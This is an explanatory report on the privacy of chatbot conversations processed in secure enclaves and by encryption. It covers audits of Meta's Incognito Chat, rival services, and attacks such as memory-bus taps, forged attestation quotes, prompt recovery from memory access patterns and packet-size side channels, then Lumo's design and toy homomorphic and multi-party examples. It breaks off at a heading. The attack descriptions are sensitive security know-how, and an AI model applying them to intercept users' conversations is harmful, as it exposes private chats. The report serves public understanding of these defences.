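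Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes several flaws that would have let a server pass attestation and still leak messages. The system loaded some configuration files after taking its measurement, so a malicious employee could have used them to run code that copied every message. The measurement also left out the tables that list the hardware for the operating system, so a malicious hypervisor could have added a fake device to them and used it to read protected memory.

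Two other flaws were in how phones checked the server. Phones relied on the security update version reported by the firmware instead of the one in AMD's signed certificate, so an outdated, vulnerable server could have passed the check as an updated one. The attestation also didn't include a random number from the phone, so anyone who broke into one enclave and stole its keys could have replayed its attestation indefinitely from a fake server anywhere.

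Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the problems completely and four partly, and gave reasons for leaving eight minor ones. Christakis and Swire write that it remedied all eight serious problems. That seems slightly too generous, because one of these was the lack of reproducible builds, and Trail of Bits still described full reproducibility as a challenge in April 2026. Meta gives the finished program files to approved researchers, but a backdoor is much harder to find there than in source code, and changing a single instruction could create one.

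Meta also keeps its models and system prompts (the standing instructions to the model) private. The log would show that a system prompt had changed, but not how. This matters for web searches because Meta relies partly on the prompts to keep personal details out of search queries.

The second company, NCC Group, spent 115 person-days reviewing the message-summary service. NCC Group (2025) examined the overall design, the code for the relay connection and attestation, the settings of the virtual machines and GPUs, and what the machines log. According to Christakis and Swire, NCC Group confirmed from the source code that the service keeps nothing between requests. It also warned that users' anonymity depends on Meta and the relay company not working together.

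Both audits took place in 2025, months before Meta announced Incognito Chat. They are good evidence about the underlying system, but they don't cover the chatbot's current model or the changes Meta has made since. The auditors examined how Meta used AMD's and Nvidia's chips, not whether the chips are sound. Meta's threat model also excludes attacks aided by a chip maker.

### Apple, Google and the smaller services

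Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024, almost two years before Incognito Chat. It handles requests from Apple's built-in AI features when the user's device isn't powerful enough to process them. Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, initially for features on its Pixel phones. Neither service was built for a general chatbot, and Google still received conversations in its Gemini app in readable form.

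Confer and Tinfoil offer private chatbots. Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messaging app Signal, runs Confer. *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as a chatbot whose conversations only the user can read. Tinfoil, a startup, also sells private inference to software developers. The table describes Apple's and Google's services as they stood in late 2025.

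| Service | Hardware | What outsiders can inspect | What it stores | What remains for a subpoena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Incognito Chat | AMD processors, Nvidia GPUs | Program files, for approved researchers; logged measurements; two audits of the earlier service | No chats | Connection records, web searches |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple's own chips | Released software, some source code, a test version for researchers | Nothing after the reply | Connection records |
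| Google Private AI Compute | Google's own AI chips | A summary of an NCC Group audit; no source code | Nothing after the reply | Connection records |
| Confer | Confidential virtual machines, Nvidia GPUs | Source code that others can rebuild; logged measurements | Chat history, as ciphertext | Account records, ciphertext |
| Tinfoil | AMD or Intel processors, Nvidia GPUs | Source code; logged measurements | No prompts from developers' software | Account records; any copies developers keep |

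Who makes the hardware affects whom the user has to trust. When Meta's server attests to its software, the signature depends on AMD's key, so Meta can't forge an attestation without AMD's help. Apple makes the chip, certifies it and runs the server, so no outside company vouches for the system. To compensate, Apple carries out unusual physical checks. It X-rays the circuit boards during manufacturing, compares the scans with reference images, and later takes sample machines out of service to examine them again.

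Apple's credentials can also carry eight bits of unspecified information for detecting fraud. Eight bits can sort users into 256 groups but not identify one user among millions.

Confer and Tinfoil let outsiders inspect more of their systems than the large companies do, but they have fewer resources and rely on open-weight models. Publishing source code helps only if somebody reads it carefully, and recent failures at other small services suggest that careful review is hard to count on. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes three of these failures.

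In early November 2026, an attacker ran malicious code inside enclaves at the company NEAR AI. A bug in another program let an outside request reach a control function that had no password, and the attacker got in through that function. In August, teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had pointed out the lack of a password but missed the bug.

Another company, Phala, lost most of its traffic after the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts sent to many AI providers and watched for anyone using them. A reseller then disconnected Phala and two others. Phala's breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the enclave's protection.

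At a third service, Venice, the key used to encrypt replies was outside the protected part of the message, and the company's own server handled it. An insider could have substituted another key and read the replies. Volunteers, including Miller, had reviewed that code four times since March without noticing the flaw. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software these three companies share. Meta's closed system has had much more expert attention, although the public can check less of it.

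### Whether OpenAI and Anthropic will follow

OpenAI has begun testing a similar mode, called Private Inference, but only for businesses. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on November 25, 2026 that a small group of customers was trying it. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the mode processes prompts and responses in attested hardware that isolates them from OpenAI. The company calls it an alpha version and hasn't published a price.

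Private Inference is half of Private Intelligence, a business package OpenAI introduced in September. The other half adds automated safety checks to zero data retention. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention*, the company's staff see only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer chooses to share the conversation.

The November test doesn't include people with personal ChatGPT accounts. For them, OpenAI has only stated a plan. During the newspapers' lawsuit in 2025, it said that it intended in the long term to add client-side encryption for ChatGPT messages, which would make them inaccessible even to OpenAI.

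Anthropic helped write a design for confidential inference in 2025, but in July 2026 it announced that it would keep conversations with its most capable models for 30 days to look for misuse, as Сизов (2026) reported in *OpenAI прагне перевершити Anthropic за допомогою нових засобів захисту конфіденційності клієнтів*. This overrode zero data retention for those models, and some business customers objected.

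In September, Anthropic offered businesses an alternative called EFS. It keeps the data in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's keys and sends safety alerts to the customer, without Anthropic employees reading the conversations. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic planned to make it generally available later in the fall. As described there, EFS changes where the records are stored, so a litigant would probably have to request them from the customer. It doesn't guarantee that Anthropic's servers can't read a prompt while answering it.

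In August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that people should have "a fully private mode for personal agents" that no provider can see into. In late September, Fried (2026) reported in *Meta needs you to believe it cares about privacy* that such an option was coming soon to Muse, Meta's new assistant. Meta can train its models on what people do with Muse unless they change the default setting.

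### Stored memories from AI glasses

Incognito Chat protects conversations partly by not retaining them. That wouldn't work for AI glasses meant to recall what somebody told the wearer last week. In September 2026, Meta announced a version of Private Processing for its glasses that retains personal data (Pogorelec, 2026, *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses*).

Before data leaves the enclave for storage, software inside encrypts it with a key from the wearer's device. Meta then stores the ciphertext. When the wearer asks about a past conversation, the device checks an enclave and gives it the key, and the enclave decrypts and searches the data.

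Meta also runs the database inside the enclave. The operator of an ordinary database could see which encrypted records the system fetched and when, and might learn something from the pattern without decrypting anything. The new version also has a stronger transparency log, which outside witnesses confirm. The glasses collect their anonymous credentials at random times, which makes it harder for Meta to link a request to the account that obtained the credential.

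Even with these improvements, Meta now stores data that investigators can demand. If police serve a warrant for last month's incognito chats, Meta can answer that it has none. For the glasses, it has an encrypted archive, which a court could order it to preserve and hand over. Investigators would then need the key, which they could try to get from the user's device. An intruder who took control of an enclave could also get more data. In an incognito chat, they would get the current conversation, but with the key to stored memories, they might be able to decrypt months of them.

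The archive may also include people who never agreed to be in it. The wearer's key protects the recordings from Meta, but the other people recorded don't hold a key. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told Fried that protecting the data during processing does nothing to stop the spread of devices that can watch and record people.

### Whether this is end-to-end encryption

In an end-to-end encrypted messaging app, only the participants' phones hold the keys, and the company passes along ciphertext. With Incognito Chat, one end is a machine in Meta's data center. Meta describes the connection as end-to-end encrypted in its white paper, but also acknowledges that the system uses "different technology which requires different security guarantees."

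The Electronic Frontier Foundation objects to treating secure enclaves as equivalent to end-to-end encryption. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the group in September 2026, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) say that end-to-end encryption helps provide mathematical guarantees that a messaging company can't access what people write. They are less concerned about AI features that run entirely on the user's device, but question whether enclaves on a company's servers solve the problem.

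Knodel, a specialist in internet policy, draws the same distinction in a set of slides. End-to-end encryption relies on mathematical problems that are hard to solve, while an enclave relies on the design of its hardware. Both also depend on the supply chain that produces the software and chips. The technologist dkg is more critical in *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, writing that confidential cloud computing has "shaky foundations", especially against a company as powerful as Meta, which owns the data center that an outside hacker would have to get into.

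Christakis and Swire accept that Private Processing isn't the same as end-to-end encryption. They list what its users have to trust, including the enclave's hardware and code, the chip maker and the relay company, and note that messages between people don't depend on these. But they call it the closest functional equivalent available when the model is too large to run on a phone. They also cite work by Chelsea Komlo and Britta Hale suggesting that what counts as end-to-end encryption depends on which parties one treats as the ends. A chatbot conversation has no second person with a phone, so the enclave is the natural other end.

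Their own term, "operator-blind processing", is more accurate because it describes the design's goal without relying on the reputation of a different technology. The two sides mostly disagree about what to compare the design with. Someone who would otherwise ask ChatGPT about an antidepressant gains a great deal from Incognito Chat, because no provider keeps a log of the conversation.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection is stronger when people use AI on other people's messages. If one member of a WhatsApp group asks for a summary, everyone's messages go to an enclave in Meta's data center, though the others may have expected them to stay on the members' phones. A WhatsApp privacy setting can block this, but someone in the group has to know about it and turn it on.

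## How hardware-protected conversations can still leak

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that a hobbyist could extract secrets from the newest Intel and AMD enclaves with less than $1,000 of equipment. Their attack, TEE.fail, requires physical access to the server. Other attacks require only control of the server's software or the ability to watch traffic between the user and the service. An eavesdropper can also record encrypted chats now and wait for a way to decrypt them.

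### Tapping a server's memory

A server's main memory is on removable boards that plug into slots. Anyone who taps the connection to these boards sees an enclave's data only as ciphertext. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe building such a tap, called an interposer, which fits between a memory board and its slot. They used tweezers, simple soldering irons and outdated signal-recording instruments from secondhand marketplaces. Earlier research had put the cost of a similar setup at about $170,000.

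The tap is useful because of how server processors encrypt memory:

ciphertext = encrypt(key, address, data)

The memory encryption key doesn't change while the machine is running, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker can't decrypt the ciphertext directly but can recognize repeats. If a program reads from a small table in an order that depends on a secret key, the attacker can work out which ciphertext belongs to which table entry, watch the reads and recover that secret key piece by piece. The researchers needed to watch only one signing operation.

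Intel's older SGX enclaves for personal computers resisted this attack because their encryption also varied with every write, so writing the same data twice produced different encrypted results. But they could encrypt only 512 MB of memory, too little even for a model small enough to run on a phone. Intel changed the design to support up to a terabyte, and it told the researchers that an update can't fix the encryption on existing chips. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper proposing a partial remedy, calls it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

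TEE.fail was the first attack of this kind on DDR5, the current type of server memory. The Hacker News' *New TEE.fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025) notes that two others had appeared only weeks before. Both worked on older DDR4 memory. WireTap, by some of the same researchers, also watched for repeated ciphertext. Battering RAM made several addresses lead to the same physical memory, so the attacker could reach data through an address the enclave did not control.

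Intel's response to *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. The paper also describes attacks on AMD's Zen 5 generation. It reports no tests of the chips that Apple and Google make for their own private services.

### What a stolen attestation key is worth

Every Intel server chip with enclaves has a key that certifies its attestation quotes. In the most damaging result, Chuang and colleagues extracted this key from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. They could then sign a quote for any computer, including one with no enclave. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an overview posted on an Ethereum research forum, the attack took about 15 minutes, and a forged quote with nonsensical measurements still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

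A dishonest operator with such a key could read the chats on a private AI service. The user's device sends a random number, and the operator's ordinary server puts it in a forged quote with the server's own public key and an approved measurement copied from the transparency log. Every check succeeds, so the device encrypts the prompt for a server that saves everything. The log can't prevent this because it lists acceptable software but doesn't show whether a particular machine is running it.

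The researchers demonstrated this on software from Phala, a confidential computing company. They ran a chatbot interface outside any enclave while passing attestation for both the Intel processor and an Nvidia GPU. For the GPU, they presented a genuine report from one in a different computer as if it were their own, so they did not have to steal a key from Nvidia. Software inside the processor's enclave normally ensures that the GPU belongs to the same machine, but a forged processor quote removes that assurance.

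The AMD result was narrower. The team extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, despite a new AMD feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but they did not report stealing AMD's attestation key. Meta's Incognito Chat runs on AMD processors. The demonstrated attack would endanger secrets on the tapped machine, but it would not by itself let Meta pass off an ordinary server as an enclave.

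Manufacturers can revoke a stolen key only if they learn it was stolen. The TEE.fail team set up a bot that issued fake quotes signed with a genuine key, and Intel updated its revocation lists in response. A verification tool that came with the bot kept accepting the fakes because it used an old copy of the list.

### When the attacker owns the building

Intel said in response to TEE.fail that its enclaves are still not meant to resist physical attacks of this type. AMD took the same position and planned no firmware updates, according to the forum overview. Nvidia also treats sophisticated physical attacks on its confidential GPUs as outside the scope of their protection.

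This position is reasonable for the customers these products were designed for. A hospital that rents servers from Microsoft mainly wants protection from hackers, other customers and rogue administrators. Microsoft guards its buildings and would lose a lot of business if it tampered with customers' machines. An outsider would have to get past the guards, open the right server and install the device.

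Chuang and colleagues point out that chip makers rely on the operator for physical security, while many applications use enclaves so that nobody has to trust the operator. That reliance is little reassurance to users of Meta's private chatbot, because the company they want to keep out also owns the data center. TEE.fail shows that the main server products are vulnerable to physical access, although RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a security guide, repeats a vendor's claim that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access".

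The chip makers' exclusion is a defensible limit on what they promise, but a provider that relies on their chips shouldn't say that it *cannot* read the chats. It would be more accurate to say that it can't read them without deliberately attacking its own hardware and hiding the attack from its staff and auditors, which is still much better protection than an ordinary chatbot offers.

One proposed remedy is to prove where a server is. *Mind the Gap*, from the Ethereum infrastructure company Flashbots, warns that an attestation looks the same whether the machine is in a major data center or a garage. Rezabek (2026) proposes that a server also prove it is in a facility run by an identifiable provider, and reviews two ways of doing so. Intel's method shows where the hardware came from but doesn't verify the host's software. Flashbots' method covers that software but is harder to integrate. Some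 blockchain projects are also starting to accept only specific processors that they know are in secure places.

These checks could help a small company that runs a private chatbot on rented servers. They would show its users that the machines are in someone else's building, where the company's staff can't easily tap them. The checks would do little for users of Incognito Chat, because proving that a server is in Meta's data center only confirms that Meta can reach it. Those users would need outside inspectors to examine the machines.

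### Attacks that need only software

A flaw in a chip's protections can let the server's owner into an enclave through the hypervisor, without anyone opening the case. The security blog Unmitigated Risk has a timeline that lists several such flaws.

The hypervisor can sometimes interfere with the protected program. CacheWarp, from 2023, was the first software attack to defeat the integrity protection in AMD's SEV-SNP. It made a program use out-of-date data. Heckler, from 2024, used badly timed interrupts, the signals that make a processor stop one task to deal with another.

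Other flaws are in the chip's own security functions. Google found that AMD processors used an unsafe method to check signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions that govern how a chip behaves. Someone with control of the server could therefore load malicious microcode. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) described a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, which date from 2021. The attack runs code on the chip's separate security processor and extracts the secret seed behind its attestation keys. A dishonest operator can then pass off an insecure machine as an updated one. This gives the operator much of what TEE.fail makes possible on Intel hardware, without any soldering. A service can avoid the problem by refusing attestations from that generation of chips.

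A third group of attacks uses memory access patterns and requires no forged quote or break in the encryption. Software splits each prompt into tokens by looking up pieces of text in a table. The table is encrypted in memory, but the hypervisor may be able to observe which small areas of memory the program accesses, and in what order. Different words lead to different areas, so the sequence can reveal the text.

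*TDXRay*, presented at a leading security conference in May 2026, used this method against Intel's TDX and reliably recovered users' prompts from one recording of memory accesses. This is arguably worse for chatbot privacy than TEE.fail, because the party the enclave is supposed to keep out can get the words of a prompt without special equipment, while the enclave runs its approved software and issues valid attestation quotes. The study covered only Intel's technology, so it doesn't show that the same attack would work against Meta's AMD machines.

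Chip makers can't easily patch this. The paper recommends, at least in the short term, techniques that disguise which memory a program is using, but these add work to every lookup. According to the paper, most enclave services leave such attacks out of their threat models and expect application developers to deal with them. Few developers have had the tools to measure how much their programs leak.

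When a patch does exist, users are among the last to benefit. Researchers normally keep a flaw secret until the manufacturer has a fix. Google reported the microcode flaw to AMD in September 2024, AMD gave its customers a fix in December, and the public learned of the problem in February 2025. Server operators then have to install the fix, and the user's app has to start rejecting machines that lack it. Until it does, a provider could keep using vulnerable firmware without the user noticing. The app's check can also fail, as Trail of Bits found when it audited WhatsApp's system before launch.

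### What packet sizes give away

An eavesdropper on the network sees only encrypted packets, but encryption doesn't hide their size or when they arrive. Chatbots usually send a reply a few words at a time, so a packet carrying "the" is smaller than one carrying "antidepressant". An enclave doesn't change this, because the encrypted reply still has to travel to the user.

Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) summarizes the earlier research. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues worked out the length of each token in a reply from packet sizes, and in many cases could reconstruct the text. Carlini and Nasr found clues to the content in the timing of replies. Many services speed up replies by having a small model predict the next few tokens and a larger one check them, so predictable text arrives faster than unusual text. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie inferred information from the number of tokens in a reply.

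Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested in *Whisper Leak* whether an eavesdropper could pick out conversations on a chosen topic. They trained software on the sizes and timing of packets from 28 language models. The software often scored above 98 percent on a measure that combines the share of target conversations it found with the share of its alerts that were correct.

That score alone doesn't show whether the method would work for surveillance, because very few conversations are about any one topic. If only one chat in 10,000 is about money laundering and the method wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, it produces about 100 false alarms for every correct flag. McDonald and Bar Or therefore tested their method at that ratio. For many of the models, every conversation it flagged was on the target topic, though it found only 5 to 20 percent of the conversations on that topic.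 An internet company carrying a million chats, 100 of them about money laundering, could in principle identify 5 to 20 of those users without wrongly flagging anyone else.

The software would probably make more errors on real networks, because it has to learn each topic and model in advance and people phrase questions in more varied ways than a test set includes. Its output is only a guess about the subject, so it would be more useful for choosing whom to investigate than for proving what someone wrote. SecurityWeek's *‘Whisper Leak’ LLM Side-Channel Attack Infers User Prompt Topics* reports that the researchers were most concerned about people under surveillance by internet providers, governments and hackers.

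*Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (Schneier, February 2026) collects three of the papers on these leaks. McDonald and Bar Or found that services could make their attack less accurate by adding random padding to packets, sending several tokens together or inserting fake packets, but none of these defenses stopped it completely. TechNadu's *LLM Side-Channel Attack ‘Whisper Leak’ Exposes Encrypted Communications* reported that some companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, had introduced defenses and some others had not. Sending the whole reply at once would hide much more, but users would have to wait for it.

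An Oblivious HTTP relay offers little protection here, because the user's internet provider can still see the packets going to and from the phone. A model that runs entirely on the user's device sends no packets to analyze.

### Recording now and decrypting later

Before a device and an enclave can exchange encrypted messages, they must agree on a secret key over a network that others may be watching. In one method, Diffie–Hellman, both sides know a prime number, such as 23, and a base, such as 5, and each picks a private number.

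1. The device picks 6 and sends 5⁶ mod 23, which is 8.
2. The enclave picks 15 and sends 5¹⁵ mod 23, which is 19.
3. The device computes 19⁶ mod 23 and the enclave computes 8¹⁵ mod 23. Both get 2, which becomes their shared secret.

An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 8 and 19. With numbers this small, they can try every exponent until they find that the device picked 6, and then compute the secret. No published method can do this in a reasonable time when the numbers are hundreds of digits long. Most modern services use elliptic curves, which apply the same idea to a different kind of arithmetic and need much shorter keys.

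An eavesdropper who records the whole encrypted exchange can try to decrypt it years later with a better method. Discarding each session's keys, as the prototype by Biderman and colleagues did, doesn't stop someone who can recalculate a key from the recording. Deletion doesn't help either, since an eavesdropper may still have the ciphertext of an incognito chat that Meta never stored.

The usual concern has been that a large enough quantum computer, if anyone built one, could solve the problems behind Diffie–Hellman, RSA and elliptic curves. The US standards agency NIST has approved replacements based on other mathematics, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys. Services often use ML-KEM together with an elliptic curve, so that an attacker has to break both.

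### The warnings of December 2026

Users now have a more immediate reason to worry about recorded traffic. On December 2, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of sensitive government systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. The announcement, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), said that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, and that adversaries were "already collecting encrypted information" to decrypt later.

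Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind "some of the cryptography that protects the internet." The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. Both now plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, years earlier than previously planned.

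The statement leaves out most of what a user would need to judge the risk. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards. They also haven't said whether the discoveries break those standards or only weaken them somewhat. The statement also omits how much an attack would cost and whether it would work on previously recorded traffic.

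In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the NSA's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts believed. The NSA's list of algorithms for operators to look for includes the common 256-bit curves but not RSA or the larger P-384 curve. The 256-bit curves protect most connections that don't yet use post-quantum methods, so Valsorda warns that attackers might be able to read past traffic much sooner than expected.

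Hurst (2026) is less sure in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*. The NSA's earlier guidance already required P-384 or large RSA keys, so it might have published the same list without any new attack. This is a good objection to the strongest part of Valsorda's case. Valsorda also notes that the NSA dropped its earlier resistance to combining ML-KEM with a 256-bit curve, but that shows the agency is in a hurry, not which algorithm is at fault, so the public evidence doesn't settle the question.

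On November 30, Anthropic published papers on the mathematics of lattices, which ML-KEM depends on, describing a theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that the attack weakens the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards only slightly. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, says it doesn't break lattice-based cryptography. The attack is no reason for services to delay adopting ML-KEM.

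None of the December announcements names a private AI service that already uses post-quantum key exchange. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), Apple and Google joined six other companies in endorsing a faster transition, but they did not describe the state of their private AI services. Meta did not sign, which doesn't show whether its systems are ahead or behind.

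A private chat has an outer encrypted connection to the relay or provider and, inside it, a second layer of encryption that only the enclave can open. Users who want to check a service can look at both. A post-quantum outer connection protects against someone recording on the user's network. Protecting against someone recording inside the provider's network, after the outer layer has been removed, requires post-quantum key exchange with the enclave itself. Upgrading either layer protects future chats but not those already recorded.

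Attestation may need replacing as well, because manufacturers sign their chips' statements with the same families of algorithms. Intel's statements, called quotes, use a 256-bit curve, and AMD's use P-384. If Valsorda is right, someone able to carry out the attack could forge an Intel quote without going near a server. Forged quotes would expose only chats sent after the forgery began.

### Who could use each weakness

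A thief with no connection to the provider can mainly exploit software flaws, and only after breaking into the server that hosts the enclave. The thief can also buy a server, extract its attestation key and pose as a genuine enclave, but then needs to get other people's chats sent to that server. This is easiest on networks that let anyone contribute a server, as several blockchain projects do. It would be much harder at Meta, whose gateway sends chats only to the company's own machines.

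Insiders already have access to the machines that handle the traffic. An administrator who controls the hypervisor could try an attack like TDXRay, and a data center technician could install a memory tap. If the service chooses servers at random, one compromised machine would expose only a fraction of any one person's chats. A group of insiders who controlled the gateway and had a stolen attestation key could collect everyone's chats. Because of the relay, they might still have to infer each writer's identity from the text.

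Intelligence agencies gain most from weaknesses in the network and the cryptography. They can record traffic on a large scale, sort it by likely topic and store it for decades without the provider's help or knowledge. They are also the most likely to find a break in a key exchange and keep it secret. A government with authority over the provider might try to order it to exploit one of these flaws, which raises separate legal questions.

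A divorce lawyer or a local detective could make little use of these flaws. They rely on asking a company for records it can read, and the flaws expose readable records only if somebody carries out an attack.

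## Encryption with keys only the user holds

An enclave can leak because a processor in the provider's data center has to hold the prompt in readable form. Companies and researchers use "encrypted AI" for two methods that give the user the key instead. Encrypted storage, which people can use today with almost no slowdown, encrypts finished chats with the user's key, but the server still processes each prompt in readable form. Computation on encrypted data lets the server answer without ever decrypting the prompt, but it is still thousands of times slower than ordinary inference.

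### How the user's key locks a chat history

Lumo is a chatbot from Proton, a Swiss company best known for encrypted email. Proton describes how the app saves a chat after the model has replied:

1. The app encrypts the prompt and the reply with a conversation key.
2. It encrypts the conversation key with a master key that is unique to the user.
3. It encrypts the master key with the user's public key. Only the matching private key can undo this, and the account password locks that private key.
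4. It sends the encrypted chat to Proton's servers for storage.

To read an old chat on a new laptop, the user logs in and enters the password, and the app unlocks the keys in reverse order. The browser also keeps a local copy of the history, encrypted in the same way. Someone who steals the laptop's hard drive can't read that copy without the password. LM Studio, by contrast, stores its chats on the disk as plain text.

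This makes the password the weak point. Anyone who obtained the locked keys could try millions of passwords on their own computers, where no login page would limit the number of guesses.

Confer, the chatbot from Signal's creator, uses a passkey instead. A passkey is a login credential that a phone or computer stores and uses only after the owner approves with a fingerprint, face or PIN. Tinfoil's chat app also protects its keys this way, and the documentation for Tinfoil's *Passkey Kit* explains the method. When the user approves, the device computes

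secret = F(passkey, label)

where the label is a fixed value from the app and F is a function whose output nobody can predict without the passkey. The same passkey and label always give the same 32-byte secret, from which the app derives its encryption keys. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible secrets, so guessing is hopeless. A service such as Apple's iCloud Keychain copies the passkey to the user's other devices, which can then compute the same secret and open the same history.

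A user who loses the passkey loses the chats. In *Please, please, please stop using passkeys for encrypting user data*, Tim Cappalli, an identity specialist quoted by Willison (2026), begged the industry to use passkeys only for logging in. People lose passkeys all the time, and many don't realize that their data depends on them. Confer at first required new users to set up a passkey, but later let them use a recovery code instead. A code written on paper still works if the user loses their phone, but anyone who finds it may be able to open the chats. If a provider kept copies of the codes to help forgetful customers, it could open the chats too, and a court could order it to do so.

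A litigant can still demand the chats from a user who holds the only key. A fingerprint that unlocks the user's phone for police may also approve use of the passkey.

### What Lumo's servers see

Proton's website for Lumo promises "Only you have access" and says that neither Proton nor anyone else can see saved conversations. Engadget's *Proton's privacy-focused Lumo chatbot encrypts all your conversations* reported that not even Proton can view a user's chats, which is true of the stored history but not of a chat in progress.

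When the user sends a prompt, the app encrypts it with a new key and encrypts that key with the public key of the server that runs the model. Proton's other machines pass along the ciphertext but can't read it. The model's server then decrypts the prompt because, as Proton puts it, "we need to provide the LLM with cleartext messages." The server keeps no log, so the app has to send the whole conversation again with every new message. If a user adds a question to a six-month-old chat, the server can read the whole chat again while it answers.

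Proton's *Lumo Privacy Policy*, last modified in May 2026, also states that Lumo processes the input and generates the output before encrypting both, after which the company is "not able to decrypt it anymore." Proton's technical description calls the connection's encryption "user-to-Lumo" and acknowledges that this isn't what people usually mean by end-to-end encryption.

The model server's key pair is also static, whereas Meta's enclave creates a new pair for Incognito Chat. Someone could record requests inside Proton's network, after the ordinary web encryption is removed, and decrypt all of them if they later obtained that one private key.

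Some of the other claims on Proton's website are overstated. Proton promises that "Lumo saves nothing on our servers," although its servers store the encrypted history. It also tells users that their data isn't shared with governments, but the policy allows disclosure if German authorities make a binding request. Proton could then hand over the account's email address, some payment details and the ciphertext. If the user has turned on web search, Lumo also sends a simplified version of the user's request to outside search services.

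Proton justifies letting the server read prompts by pointing out that the alternative, homomorphic encryption, is far too slow. In *Implement TEE-Based Confidential Computing for Lumo Inference*, a request on Proton's feedback site, a customer calls this a false dichotomy because Proton could run the model in an enclave. The customer is right, since Confer already combines an encrypted history with an enclave. If either service receives a demand for last year's saved chats, it can produce only ciphertext. But Lumo's users depend on Proton's promise not to log new prompts, much as business customers depend on a provider's promise under zero data retention.

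### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with numbers it can't read. In a toy version, the user's device picks a secret key, 123, and does all its arithmetic modulo 1,000, keeping only the last three digits.

1. To encrypt the number 2, the device first multiplies it by 100. It then picks a random number, 7, and a small error, 1, and computes 7 × 123 + 200 + 1 = 1,062, or 62 modulo 1,000. The ciphertext is the pair (7, 62).
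2. The server multiplies the hidden number by a model weight of 3. It does this by multiplying both halves of the pair, which gives (21, 186).
3. The device computes 186 − 21 × 123 = −2,397, or 603 modulo 1,000. It rounds to the nearest hundred and gets 6.

The server never had the key. Anyone could guess a three-digit key, so real systems use keys made of thousands of secret numbers. The deliberate errors then make the key extremely hard to work out from the ciphertexts.

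The errors also cause the main difficulty, because they grow during computation. In the example, the error grew from 1 to 3, and if it passed 50, the device would round to the wrong answer. Before that happens, the server has to refresh the ciphertext through bootstrapping, a computationally intensive procedure that in effect runs the decryption calculation while the data stays encrypted.

Most recent work on running language models on encrypted data uses a scheme called CKKS, which packs tens of thousands of approximate numbers into each ciphertext. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete system for a model with 8 billion parameters. The user's device splits the prompt into tokens, looks up the list of numbers that represents each token, and encrypts those lists. The server, which holds the model's weights in plaintext, runs all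 32 layers on the ciphertext and returns an encrypted result that only the device can decrypt. The server still learns the prompt's length and how long the calculation took.

### Splitting the prompt between servers

Secure multi-party computation uses several servers, ideally run by independent companies. The user's device splits every number in the prompt into random-looking shares and sends one share to each server.

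Suppose two servers do arithmetic modulo 101 and the input is 7. The device picks 40 at random and sends it to one server, then sends 68 to the other, because 40 + 68 = 108, which is 7 modulo 101. The model has to multiply the input by a weight of 3.

| | Share received | Multiplied by 3 | Result modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server A | 40 | 120 | 19 |
| Server B | 68 | 204 | 2 |
| Sum, modulo 101 | 7 | | 21 |

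The device adds 19 and 2 to get the right answer, 21. Server A's share reveals nothing about the input, because the share was equally likely to be 40 whatever the input was.

The servers could do this multiplication separately because both knew the weight. A language model must also multiply hidden numbers by each other, for example when it compares two words of the prompt. For that, the servers need shares of two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and of their product, all prepared in advance. To multiply *x* by *y*, they reveal only *d* = *x* − *a* and *e* = *y* − *b*, then use

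*xy* = *de* + *db* + *ea* + *ab*

With *x* = 7, *y* = 5, *a* = 10 and *b* = 20, the servers reveal −3 and −15, and the formula gives 45 − 60 − 150 + 200 = 35. Each multiplication needs a new pair of random numbers and requires the servers to exchange messages.

### Why the small steps cost the most

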